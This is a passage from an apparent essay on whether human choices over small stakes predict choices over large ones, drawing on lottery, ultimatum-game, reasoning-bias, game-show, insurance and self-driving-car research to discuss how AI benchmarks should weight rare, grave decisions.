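| $40 | $10.00 | $5.62 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $5.69 |

An observer who had seen only the $20 gamble could not tell whether the $20,000 one was worth $5,000 or less than a sandwich.

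This example is a little too easy. An experimenter who also offered a 50% chance of $40 would soon find out which function was wrong, and the gambling benchmarks do vary their payoffs. But it is easy to construct a pair that they could never separate. Let the first person keep square-root utility throughout. Let a new second person have the same utility up to $256, and above that

u(x) = 16 + 8(1 − e^(−(x − 256)/256)).

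The new curve joins the old one smoothly and keeps rising but levels off at 24. These two people would value every gamble with payoffs between $0 and $256 identically, whether the benchmark had 13 such gambles or 13,000. For a 50% chance of $20,000, the second person's expected utility is half of 24, or 12. Because 12 is the square root of 144, their certainty equivalent is $144. The first person's is $5,000.

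A researcher may be right to prefer the plain square root because it is simpler, but the small gambles did not show that it is correct. One choice with a large prize would be better evidence than any number of further small ones. Kaur makes the same observation about AI tests. A single attempt that provokes 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts that don't distinguish the two.

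The extrapolation can also give an absurd answer. Rabin's calibration theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), shows that under expected utility theory, modest caution about small gambles implies extreme caution about large ones. Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, however rich they were, and each extra dollar adds no more to their utility than the one before. Let r be the utility they would lose by losing $100 now.

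Because they refuse the flip, gaining $110 can add at most r. If they were $110 richer, they would refuse it again. The $100 they would then be risking is part of the $110 they have just gained, and is worth at most 10/11 of r, so the next $110 can add no more than that. Each further $110 has a limit 10/11 as high as the last, and all the money in the world can add at most

r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

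In the other direction the amounts grow. Losing the first $200 costs at least 2r, and the minimum cost of each further $200 is 1.1 times the one before. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

Since 12.2r is more than 11r, this person must refuse a coin flip that either loses $1,000 or wins $1 billion. Many people would refuse the small flip, but hardly anyone with $1,000 to spare would refuse the large one.

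Rabin's theorem assumes that the person would refuse the flip however rich they were. The statistician Gelman (2005) identified this as the key assumption, a stronger one than Rabin's description of the theorem suggests. The conclusion does not apply to someone who refuses the flip today but would accept it with another $5,000 in the bank.

Cox and Sadiraj made a different reply in 2006, which Schechter (2006) summarises in a paper also called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. They argued that the problem affects expected utility only when it applies to a person's total wealth, and not when it applies to income. If utility depends on what a gamble adds or takes away, each gamble is measured from zero, however rich the person already is. Refusing the flip when $110 richer then adds no new information about the utility function, so the chain of inequalities can't begin. The theory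 no longer implies absurd choices, but this doesn't help anyone extrapolate. An observer can use the small flip to learn only about utility between a loss of $100 and a gain of $110, and a loss of $1,000 lies outside that range.

Giving up expected utility does not necessarily avoid this problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a broad class of rival theories. Rabin suspected that loss aversion explains most refusals of small gambles. If so, those refusals reflect how people feel about losing any amount and do not measure how they would treat their savings. Experiments with larger payments can measure how risk aversion changes as the stakes rise. The theorem shows only that we should not expect to deduce this change from choices over a few dollars.

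### A score that includes the tail

The simplest remedy is to sample tail decisions at a higher rate than they naturally occur. Suppose the benchmark still has 10,000 items, but 2,000 of them are tail decisions instead of 20. For a model with a true tail error rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimate falls from 6.7 percentage points to 0.7. The number of ordinary items drops from 9,980 to 8,000, which raises the standard error on those only slightly, from 0.40 points to 0.45 for a model that gets 20% of them wrong.

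Plain accuracy on the new mixture would be misleading in the opposite way, because tail decisions do not make up a fifth of anyone's choices. The evaluator therefore has to weight each group of items back to its real frequency, and then by cost:

H = Σ f_g c_g e_g,

where f_g is how often decisions of group g occur in the intended use, c_g is the cost of an error and e_g is the model's error rate in that group. With two groups, this is the earlier formula again. What has changed is that the tail error rate now comes from 2,000 items and not from 20.

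How far to oversample tail decisions depends on how much harm errors do and how expensive the items are to collect. If all items are equally expensive, a standard result from survey sampling is that the number of items in each group should be proportional to f_g c_g √(e_g(1 − e_g)), where f_g is the group's share of real use, c_g is the harm from an error, and e_g is the error rate. For model B, with tail decisions at 0.2% of real use, about 13% of the items should be tail decisions if a tail error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and about 60% if it does 1,000 times as much. Real tail decisions are much more expensive to collect than gambles, which would lower both percentages, though probably not to 0.2%.

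Which model is best also depends on how much more harmful an error on a rare decision is than an ordinary error. The table gives the total harm on the original 10,000 items, in units of one ordinary error.

| Cost of a tail error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,511 | 1,998 | 3,992 | A |
| 10 | 1,637 | 2,016 | 3,992 | A |
| 100 | 2,897 | 2,196 | 3,992 | B |
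| 1,000 | 15,497 | 3,996 | 3,992 | C, barely |
| 10,000 | 141,497 | 21,996 | 3,992 | C |

C ranks first in the last two rows only because of the two tail items that B got wrong. C's perfect record doesn't rule out a true tail error rate of 13.9%, which would make its expected harm about 6,800 at a ratio of 1,000. Cost-weighting magnifies sampling error, so a weighted score from 20 tail items can be less reliable than the accuracy figure it replaces. An evaluator should report the tail error rate separately, with the number of items and a confidence interval, so that readers can see how much a ranking depends on a few cases.

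### Disagreement about costs

A benchmark builder who counts a badly predicted medical decision as 1,000 times worse than a badly chosen film is making a value judgement, because there is no objective way to set that ratio. Reporting plain accuracy is also a value judgement, since it weights the two errors equally, and few people would defend that weighting if they had to state it.

In many comparisons, people don't have to agree on how many times worse a tail error is than an ordinary one. If one model is better on both ordinary and tail items, it ranks higher whatever the ratio. Otherwise, the evaluator can publish the ratio at which the two models are equally good. On the recorded errors, someone who thinks a tail error is 200 times as bad as an ordinary one and someone who thinks it is 900 times as bad should both prefer B to A and to C.

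Disagreement about how bad each error would be matters even less when deciding how much to test. Kaur derives the amount of evidence an evaluator needs from how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to cause an unnecessary delay. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a delay, the evaluator needs 9,204 clean results. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the same formula requires about 13,800. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so this tenfold increase in the ratio makes the test only about half again as large.

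The harm a wrong prediction does depends on how it is used. If a psychologist wrongly predicts that a woman will continue her father's treatment, nothing happens to him. If a hospital relied on that prediction instead of asking her, he could go through weeks of treatment that she would have refused on his behalf. If the hospital relied on a wrong prediction that she would refuse treatment, he could die. Different families would weigh these two errors differently. A benchmark can't fix those weights in advance, but it can record the two kinds of error separately so that prospective users can apply their own.

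### The curse of rarity in driving

Engineers who build self-driving cars have faced this problem for years. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare, and can arise in so many ways, that most available data contain very little information about them. Ordinary driving can outnumber the critical cases by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing a dataset handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

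Their central result concerns training. A neural network learns by calculating a change to the model from each example and averaging those changes over many examples. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples carry useful information about safety, and the rest add only noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if that noise were removed. With 20 tail decisions in 10,000 items, that factor is 500.

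The result probably overstates the difficulty for human choice, because Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples are useless on average. The Swiss findings on general risk preference give some reason to doubt that assumption. Testing fitted models on unfamiliar decisions would show how much they can learn about grave decisions from ordinary ones.

In the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that a training set should contain near misses as well as crashes, since a model also has to learn how crashes are avoided. The equivalent for human choice would be people who came close to taking a grave step but didn't. A model trained on data about kidney donors learns little about who donates unless the data also include people who considered donating and declined.

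Oversampling brings a risk of false alarms. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods for predicting dangerous events tend either to be too cautious or to miss some of them. They propose training in stages, increasing the concentration of rare events at each stage. An AI adviser that had to recognise tail decisions before treating them with special care would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. If it caught 18 of the 20 tail decisions in the example and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary choices, about 85% of its warnings would be false.

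Driving researchers can test for rare dangers in simulation, a tool that researchers on human choice lack. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability of a dangerous outcome from simulated traffic, without waiting for accidents on the road. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that virtual vehicles trained to create dangerous situations made testing thousands of times faster. These methods need a simulator with realistic traffic. To simulate a family deciding whether to end treatment, a researcher would need a good model of how families make that decision, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test.

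Self-driving has also progressed by accumulating miles. In 2024, Liu and Feng wrote that no car able to drive itself without human backup was commercially available. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of an expected 58. For this comparison, Waymo reweights the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

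In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its page shows as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, while the human rate there is 0.22. Atlanta's figures alone therefore can't show that the cars are safer in this respect, although the combined figures for all the cities can. Liu and Feng's preprint puts the human rate for fatal events at about one per 100 million miles, so even a record of no deaths in 271 million miles would leave an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the human level. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that catastrophic crashes are so infrequent that the counts remain small.

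Nobody counts the grave decisions people face, or how often a model would have predicted them wrongly. Waymo, by contrast, knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a serious crash usually leaves a police report.

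## Experiments that raise the money at stake

Nobody can tell from someone's choices over a few dollars how cautious they would be over a few thousand. Experimenters can instead offer the same choice at both sizes and pay out, but this quickly gets expensive, so those who have tried it have mostly used small samples or worked in places where a few hundred dollars is several months' pay. They find that when the sums are large, people take fewer risks and are less willing to reject an unfair offer, but still make most of the same reasoning mistakes.

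### Holt and Laury's lottery menu

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) used a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each lottery has a 10% chance of paying its higher amount. That chance rises by 10 percentage points with each choice, so the tenth choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. The risky lottery has the higher average payoff from the fifth choice on, so a person who cared only about averages would make four safe choices and then switch. Each further safe choice is a sign of risk aversion. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the ten choices at random and played the chosen lottery for cash.

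The 212 participants were mostly students at three American universities, along with some business school faculty. All of them filled in the small menu. Most then faced it again with the amounts multiplied by 20, for imagined money, real money or both. Nineteen people repeated it at 50 times the original amounts and 18 at 90 times. At 90 times, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. To play for the larger real sums, participants had to give up whatever they had won on the small menu, and all of them agreed to.

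| Amounts | Safe choices out of ten, imagined money | Safe choices out of ten, real money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

With real money, the share of safe choices rose from 52% on the small menu to 72% when the amounts were multiplied by 90, but with imagined money it stayed near 50%. Six of the 18 people in the sessions with the largest amounts chose the safe option whenever the risky one could leave them with $9, and switched only in the tenth row, where the $346.50 was certain. Of the 93 people who answered both the real and imagined versions at 20 times the amounts, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and seven were less cautious.

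Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on imagined choices over large sums. They defended the method by supposing that people usually know what they would do if the choice were real. Holt and Laury conclude that people don't know this when the sums are large, and that they typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. This is a problem for anyone building a benchmark, because imagined questions are the only affordable way to study choices over very large sums.

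The extra caution disappeared when participants went back to the small menu at the end, where they made about as many safe choices as they had at the start. Men made on average about half a safe choice fewer than women on the small menu, but Holt and Laury found no such gap when the real payoffs were high. A model that had learned from small gambles to predict more risk-taking by men would have wrongly predicted the same gap at high stakes.

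The two imaginary people of the previous section, one with square-root utility and one with exponential utility, both fail to match these results. Square-root utility is one case of a power function, u(x) = x^(1−r), with r = 0.5. Multiplying every prize by k gives

u(kx) = k^(1−r) u(x),

so the utility of both lotteries rises by the same factor and the person switches in the same row as before. A power function therefore predicts no change at any scale. Exponential utility has the opposite fault, since multiplying the prizes by 20 has the same effect as making the person 20 times as risk averse. Holt and Laury calculate that an exponential function which predicts five safe choices on the small menu predicts nine at 20 times the amounts, where people made six.

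A hybrid of the two fits the averages well over the whole range:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−a·x^(1−r)))/a, with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029.

But they fitted the formula to prizes between ten cents and $346.50, and it is unreliable for much larger ones. It implies that a 50% chance of $20,000 and a 50% chance of $20 million are both worth $77.

### Practice or stakes?

In this design, everyone who played for large sums had already filled in the small menu, so some of their extra caution could have come from practice or from the contrast between the two menus. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested this with 178 people at the University of South Carolina, in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Of these, 123 filled in the small menu and then one with ten times the amounts, while 55 saw only the larger menu. The first group averaged 5.3 safe choices on the small menu and 6.4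 on the larger one, while the second group averaged 6.0. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Harrison and colleagues estimated that the true effect of the stakes was a little over half the apparent one. They still agreed that risk aversion rises with the stakes.

Holt and Laury's reply, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), added data from 216 students at the University of Virginia. This time 168 of them saw one menu each, so order could not matter. Their average numbers of safe choices were:

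| | Original amounts | 20 times the amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Imagined money | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The other 48 students filled in both real-money menus, starting with the small one, and their average also rose by one safe choice, from 6.1 to 7.1. They were more cautious than the single-menu groups at both sizes, but they were already more cautious on the small menu, before order could have had any effect. One student declined to play for the larger sums, saying that she had already earned enough. The size of the order effect remains uncertain, but higher stakes also increased caution in the single-menu groups, where order could play no part.

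A change of one safe choice in ten is large by the standards of a benchmark. Suppose a model had learned the exact share of people who choose the safe lottery in each row of the small menu, and predicted the same shares for the large menu. Its predictions would be too low by 10 percentage points on average, so its mean squared error would be at least 0.10², or 0.01. The best choices13k network had a slightly smaller error, 0.0091, across all kinds of gamble. In the original experiment's 90-times sessions, the share of safe choices rose by 19 points, though order may have contributed to the rise. The same model's error there would be at least 0.036.

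Other researchers had seen caution grow with the stakes before Holt and Laury did. Holt and Laury cite Hans Binswanger's 1980 experiments with low-income farmers in rural India, most of whom were risk averse and tended to become more so as the payoffs rose. In 1992 Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata reported from China that people became less risk seeking as prizes grew. Their results also depended heavily on how they asked people to price a lottery. People who named a selling price for a lottery they owned appeared to like risk, while people who named a buying price appeared to dislike it.

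### Real losses

These experiments all offered gains. Prospect theory predicts that people's attitude to risk will reverse when gains become losses. In Kahneman and Tversky's imagined choices, 80% of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but when the amounts were losses, only 8% preferred the sure loss. The theory explains this with a value function whose curve for losses is roughly a mirror image of its curve for gains.

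Laury and Holt (2005), in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*, tested this reversal with 253 people and a similar ten-row menu. The outcomes ranged from $0.20 to $7.70, as gains in one version and losses in the other. In the high-stakes sessions, they multiplied the amounts by 15, so a participant could lose up to $115.50. Participants in the real-money sessions covered their losses from their earnings in an earlier task, which averaged about $43 in the low-stakes sessions and $140 in the high-stakes ones.

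With imagined money, more than half of the people who were risk averse about gains were risk seeking about losses. With real money, this reversal was much less common, and the most frequent pattern was risk aversion about both gains and losses. Raising the amounts made the reversal less common with both real and imagined money, so larger imagined sums sometimes change what people choose.

The choices13k experiment is closer to the imagined version, because participants lost no real money. A model fitted to it may well overestimate how willing people are to gamble when they face a loss, which matters because many grave decisions involve mostly losses. Even Laury and Holt's participants lost only money they had earned the same day, which may hurt less than losing savings.

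### Splitting a sum of money

Stakes can also change how people treat each other. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other player, the responder, can accept or reject the offer, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. Responders often reject offers below 20% or 30% of the sum, even though accepting any amount would leave them richer.

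Rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game costs more when the sum being split is larger. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game for *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) in Indian villages where a day's wages were about 100 rupees. A responder who turned down a tenth of 20 rupees lost 2 rupees, or about ten minutes' pay, while one who turned down a tenth of 20,000 rupees lost 20 days' pay.

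Andersen and colleagues used sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, worth between $0.41 and $410. They designed the game to encourage low offers because there might otherwise have been too few to study. Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the sum was larger. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an outline of the paper, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but one in 24 at the highest stakes, which were on the order of a year's income.

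One rejection in 24 is weak evidence about the exact rate, which could be as high as 18% by the 95% limit used in the previous section. But it suggests that people keep rejecting unfair offers well above ordinary laboratory stakes, then largely stop as the stakes rise further. A researcher who raised the sum a hundredfold, to a month's income, could reasonably have concluded that people still reject unfair offers when the stakes are high.

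Offers are less sensitive to the size of the sum. Andersen and colleagues' proposers did offer a smaller share as the sum grew, but most studies have not found this. In the Slovak Republic, Slonim and Roth increased the sum 25-fold, to about 62 hours' wages, without any effect on offers. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants, and left out studies with imagined money. In ultimatum games, offers at low and high stakes differed by only 0.02 standard deviations on average. Larney and colleagues suggest that a larger sum makes it more expensive both to be generous and to have an offer rejected, and that these two effects cancel out.

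In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer, so the proposer can keep everything without risk. People gave slightly less at higher stakes, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. The difference tended to be bigger in studies with a wider gap between their lowest and highest sums, and Larney and colleagues' regression predicts a difference of 0.44 standard deviations for a hundredfold increase. The typical dictator study had a highest stake of only $20, so the average probably understates the effect of larger sums.

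Participants in donation experiments often give a charity everything they have received, though hardly anyone donates a whole month's pay. *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* compared donations from lottery prizes of €5, €100 and €1,000, with about 170 people at each level, and found that nobody gave away the entire prize when the stakes were high. A model trained on ordinary dictator games would predict that some people do so even then.

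### Reasoning errors for a month's income

Economists have long suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because they have little reason to think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind with a chance to win a bonus for a correct answer. Enke and colleagues randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings.

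They chose questions that have correct answers and that people are known to get wrong. One gave the following facts about a breast cancer test: 1% of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. The student had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. By Bayes' rule it is

(0.01 × 0.80)/(0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%,

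but most people guess much higher because they neglect how rare the cancer is.

Another kind of question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. In the card task, students saw four cards and chose which to turn over to check a rule such as "all cards with an even number on one side are green on the other". In the anchoring task, each student saw an arbitrary number generated from their phone number and year of birth. They said whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity.

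The cancer and card questions each came in an abstract version and a more familiar one, making six tasks in all. The table compares the two bonuses. Its last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is the largest improvement consistent with the data.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (points) | Largest plausible improvement (points) |
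|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Rare conditions, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Rare conditions, familiar | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, familiar | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

On the anchoring task, students took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the arbitrary number influenced them just as much. A number 60 points higher raised their estimates by about 30 points with either bonus.

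Response times rose by about 40% on average across the six tasks, so the students evidently noticed the money and tried harder. Yet only the questions with tempting wrong answers showed a statistically significant improvement, and students still got about half of those wrong. The results for the familiar versions are less conclusive than those for the abstract ones, because their confidence intervals include a useful improvement.

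Enke and colleagues argue that effort helps people reject a bad first guess, but that most of these problems require a way of looking at the question that more time doesn't provide. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and economics students forecast that performance would improve by an average of 25% between the small bonus and the large one. They correctly expected the errors to persist but overestimated the effect of the larger bonus.

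This is the best evidence in favour of learning from cheap experiments. If a model has to predict which mistakes people make with probabilities, data from $1.30 questions seem almost as good as data from $130 ones. The finding is less informative about a patient who gets a positive cancer test, because she would have days to think and could ask a doctor what the test means. The students in Enke and colleagues' experiment had minutes and worked alone at a computer, even when the reward was high.

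### Paying nothing and paying a little

Several large studies have found that payment hardly matters, which seems to contradict Holt and Laury. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment run from Frankfurt and Innsbruck with 838 private investors, 251 professional investors and 638 students. Everyone took four standard tests of risk-taking, including Holt and Laury's menu. Some received only a fixed fee, while others could also win money based on one of their choices. The largest possible prize was €60 for investors and €15 for students.

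Four tests on three groups gave 12 comparisons between the fixed fee and the prize, and ten showed no significant difference. Both exceptions came from Holt and Laury's menu, on which students and professional investors were 0.27 standard deviations more cautious when they could win money. The study had enough professional investors to detect a difference of 0.42 standard deviations reliably, so it could easily have missed a smaller one in that group.

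Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, asked the same question outside the laboratory, where carrying cash can put researchers at risk and lottery prizes can cause resentment between neighbours. They shortened Holt and Laury's menu to five rows and gave it to 360 parents in Nigeria, 360 parents in Honduras and about 180 students in Spain. In each country, they paid a third of the participants, did not pay another third, and told the rest that one person in ten would be paid.

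| Country | Safe choices out of five, all paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2.85 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Nigeria | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3.09 |
| Honduras | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

Paying everyone made no significant difference to the number of safe choices in any of the three countries. In Spain and Nigeria, Brañas-Garza and colleagues could also rule out an effect of half a safe choice or more, but the Honduran data were too noisy for that. Paying one person in ten made the Spanish students less cautious, for unclear reasons. The sums were tiny. The Nigerian parents who played for money won 33 cents on average.

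These studies compare no money with a little money. Holt and Laury's main result compares a little money with a lot, so the results can differ without contradicting each other. Their Virginia data contain both comparisons. On the small menu, students made 5.7 safe choices with real money and 5.6 with imagined money, a negligible difference. On the menu with 20 times the amounts, the gap was a full safe choice. A researcher who ran only the small menu would correctly report that payment makes no difference, but would be wrong to assume the same about larger sums. Hackethal and colleagues say they can't tell whether their findings hold at high stakes.

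The evidence on larger sums is also mixed. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Anton Kühberger and others in which imagined choices matched real ones for both small and large payoffs. They also cite a 2010 study of Canadian tree planters that found no difference in risk preferences between low and high stakes. Still, most of the experiments here suggest that people become more cautious as real payoffs rise, and the Virginia data are hard to dismiss because each student saw only one menu.

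The paid-versus-unpaid results suggest that paying benchmark participants a few cents per choice, as in choices13k, is probably not much worse than paying them a few dollars. Unpaid questions may do nearly as well if the aim is to predict choices about small sums. But the results also imply that adding small payments to a survey question about a large sum would not make the answers more realistic.

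### What carries over to larger sums

In these experiments, behaviour shifts when higher stakes change how much money people must give up or risk to do something they want. Rejecting an insulting offer costs little when the sum is 20 rupees, and so does taking a chance on a lottery when the worst result is ten cents instead of $1.60. People do both less often when the cost rises. Reasoning errors persist at higher stakes because students who don't see how to solve a problem can't solve it by trying harder. Ultimatum offers also stay about the same, but perhaps only because two changes in cost happen to offset each other, so they might not stay constant at much higher stakes.

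If this is right, a model fitted to small gambles should predict which mistakes people will make better than it predicts how much risk they will accept. It could also predict the direction of a preference correctly but not its strength, since most people are already risk averse on Holt and Laury's small-stakes menu and become more so as the stakes rise. When an adviser has to decide whether someone would accept a risky treatment, the answer may depend on how strong the preference is.

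None of these studies reaches the stakes of a major life decision. A month's income is about one five-hundredth of what a person earns over a 40-year career, and even Andersen and colleagues' largest sum was about a year's income, to be shared between two players. Game-show contestants have played for more, but they too mostly choose between gains. Researchers also rightly protect participants from real harm. A Nairobi student who missed the $130 bonus still went home with a 450-shilling fee.

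## Real decisions with large consequences for money and work

Television companies can afford larger stakes than any university can. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants on the game show of the same name in the Netherlands, the United States and Germany. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Dutch edition, or 16 years' income for the median household, compared with about €100,000 in the American edition and €25,000 in the German one.

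### Luck and risk in a game show

A contestant starts by choosing one of 26 briefcases, which in the Dutch edition contain amounts from one cent to €5 million. They keep it shut and open six of the others, revealing prizes they have not won. A banker then offers to buy their briefcase for a sure sum. If the contestant says "Deal", they take the money and the game ends. If they say "No Deal", they open more briefcases and get a new offer, up to nine times. Early offers are usually below 10% of the average remaining prize, while late ones are close to the average. The game takes very little skill, and contestants know all the prizes and the odds, which is unusual for decisions about this much money.

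Frank, a Dutch contestant, turned down €75,000 in the sixth round, when the average remaining prize was €102,006. He then opened the briefcase containing €500,000, and the average fell to €2,508. By the ninth round he had two prizes left, €10 and €10,000, and the banker offered €6,000. Frank refused, although the gamble's average payoff was only €5,005, and won €10. Some lucky contestants were just as bold. Susanne, a German contestant, had only €100,000 and €150,000 left. She turned down a sure €125,000 and won €150,000.

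To check whether these two were typical, Post and colleagues sorted the contestants in each round by their luck so far. Contestants counted as unlucky if their average prize would be in the lowest third even after the best possible next pick, and as lucky if it would be in the highest third even after the worst possible pick. The table shows the share of offers each group accepted from the second round on.

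| Version | Unlucky | In between | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Classroom, average prize €40 | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Smaller sums alone don't seem to explain why unlucky contestants were bolder. If they did, the lucky contestants, who had the most money in play, should have been the most cautious, but they accepted fewer offers than the middle group. The unlucky Dutch contestants also had more at stake, on average, than the middle groups in Germany and the United States, yet only the unlucky groups were risk seeking overall.

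Prospect theory can explain this if people keep measuring gains and losses from what they used to expect. Post and colleagues illustrate this with the value function

v(x) = (x − R)^0.88 if x is above R, and −2.25(R − x)^0.88 if it is below,

where R is the reference point. Take a gamble with equal chances of €25,000 and €75,000. For a contestant who expects €50,000, the gamble is a possible loss or gain of €25,000. Losses count for more, so its certainty equivalent is only €44,169. A contestant who is still hoping for €75,000 can at best break even, and would want at least €52,255 to give up the gamble. Someone who expected only €25,000 cannot lose, and values it at €47,745. A benchmark that lists only amounts and probabilities would treat these three people as facing the same problem.

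Prospect theory with a slowly adjusting reference point fitted 85% of the Dutch choices, compared with 76% for expected utility. Dutch contestants refused 164 of the 214 offers in the analysis, so a model that always predicted "No Deal" would have been right 77% of the time, slightly more often than expected utility.

### The same game for €40 and €400

In a single show, a contestant's luck and the money still in play rise and fall together. To separate them, Post and colleagues staged the game at Erasmus University with a host, cameras and a noisy audience. Forty students played for an average prize of about €40 and another 40 for about €400, with briefcases and offers taken from real Dutch episodes. Raising the stakes tenfold made almost no difference to the students' choices. In both versions they stopped at round 6.9 on average, and the best offer they refused averaged 82.4% of the remaining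 prizes' average value in one and 82.5% in the other. Earlier luck affected them much as it had affected the television contestants.

People took more risks after very bad or very good luck both in the €40 game and when playing for €400,000, which is a good reason not to dismiss small-stakes experiments. The prospect theory parameters were also roughly the same in the two classroom versions.

A utility function defined over absolute sums in euros did much worse. Post and colleagues had to rescale theirs by a factor of about ten to fit the larger classroom game. They also tried the function that Holt and Laury had estimated from laboratory gambles, which implied that television contestants would generally accept the banker's first offer, but none ever did. It therefore matters which rule a modeller carries over from small gambles, because only the one based on sums relative to expectations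 survived the change of scale.

The classroom result is less precise than the two identical averages suggest. If the students' stopping rounds varied as much as the Dutch contestants' did, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the averages would be about 0.8 of a round. The Dutch contestants, who played for a thousand times as much as the better-paid students, stopped at round 5.2 on average. This may reflect the greater caution at high stakes that Holt and Laury found, but the contestants also differed from the students in many other ways. Other teams' results vary. Post and colleagues cite a study of the Italian edition that found contestants were nearly risk neutral about small sums and risk averse about large ones.

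Contestants are not a random sample of the public. Before the last question of the qualifying quiz, the two remaining Dutch players could leave with a prize worth at least €20,000, so the more cautious players may never have reached the main game. American producers seem to have chosen contestants partly for their looks and personalities. Contestants also could not lose their own money. Frank's bad luck reduced only his potential winnings, and he still left with €10. His boldness may not predict how someone would act after losing half their savings.

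### Several insurance policies, one buyer

People who buy insurance are protecting their own money and, unlike game-show contestants, weren't selected by a television producer. But an observer can't see what risks they think they face. Suppose a household pays an extra $100 a year to lower its deductible (the part of a claim it pays itself) by $500. If it puts the chance of a claim at 25%, the extra cover is worth $125 on average, more than it costs. If it puts the chance at 5%, the cover is worth only $25 on average, so the household must be very cautious to buy it. The observer sees the same purchase in both cases. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues discuss problems of this kind in their survey of the research, *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*.

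One response is to compare several choices by the same household. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared households' choices of deductibles for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that a household is equally risk averse about both, and found that many households were more cautious about their homes. But the test assumes that households know their true chances of a claim and maximise expected utility. A family that overestimates the risk of a burglary would appear to have different risk preferences for its house and its car.

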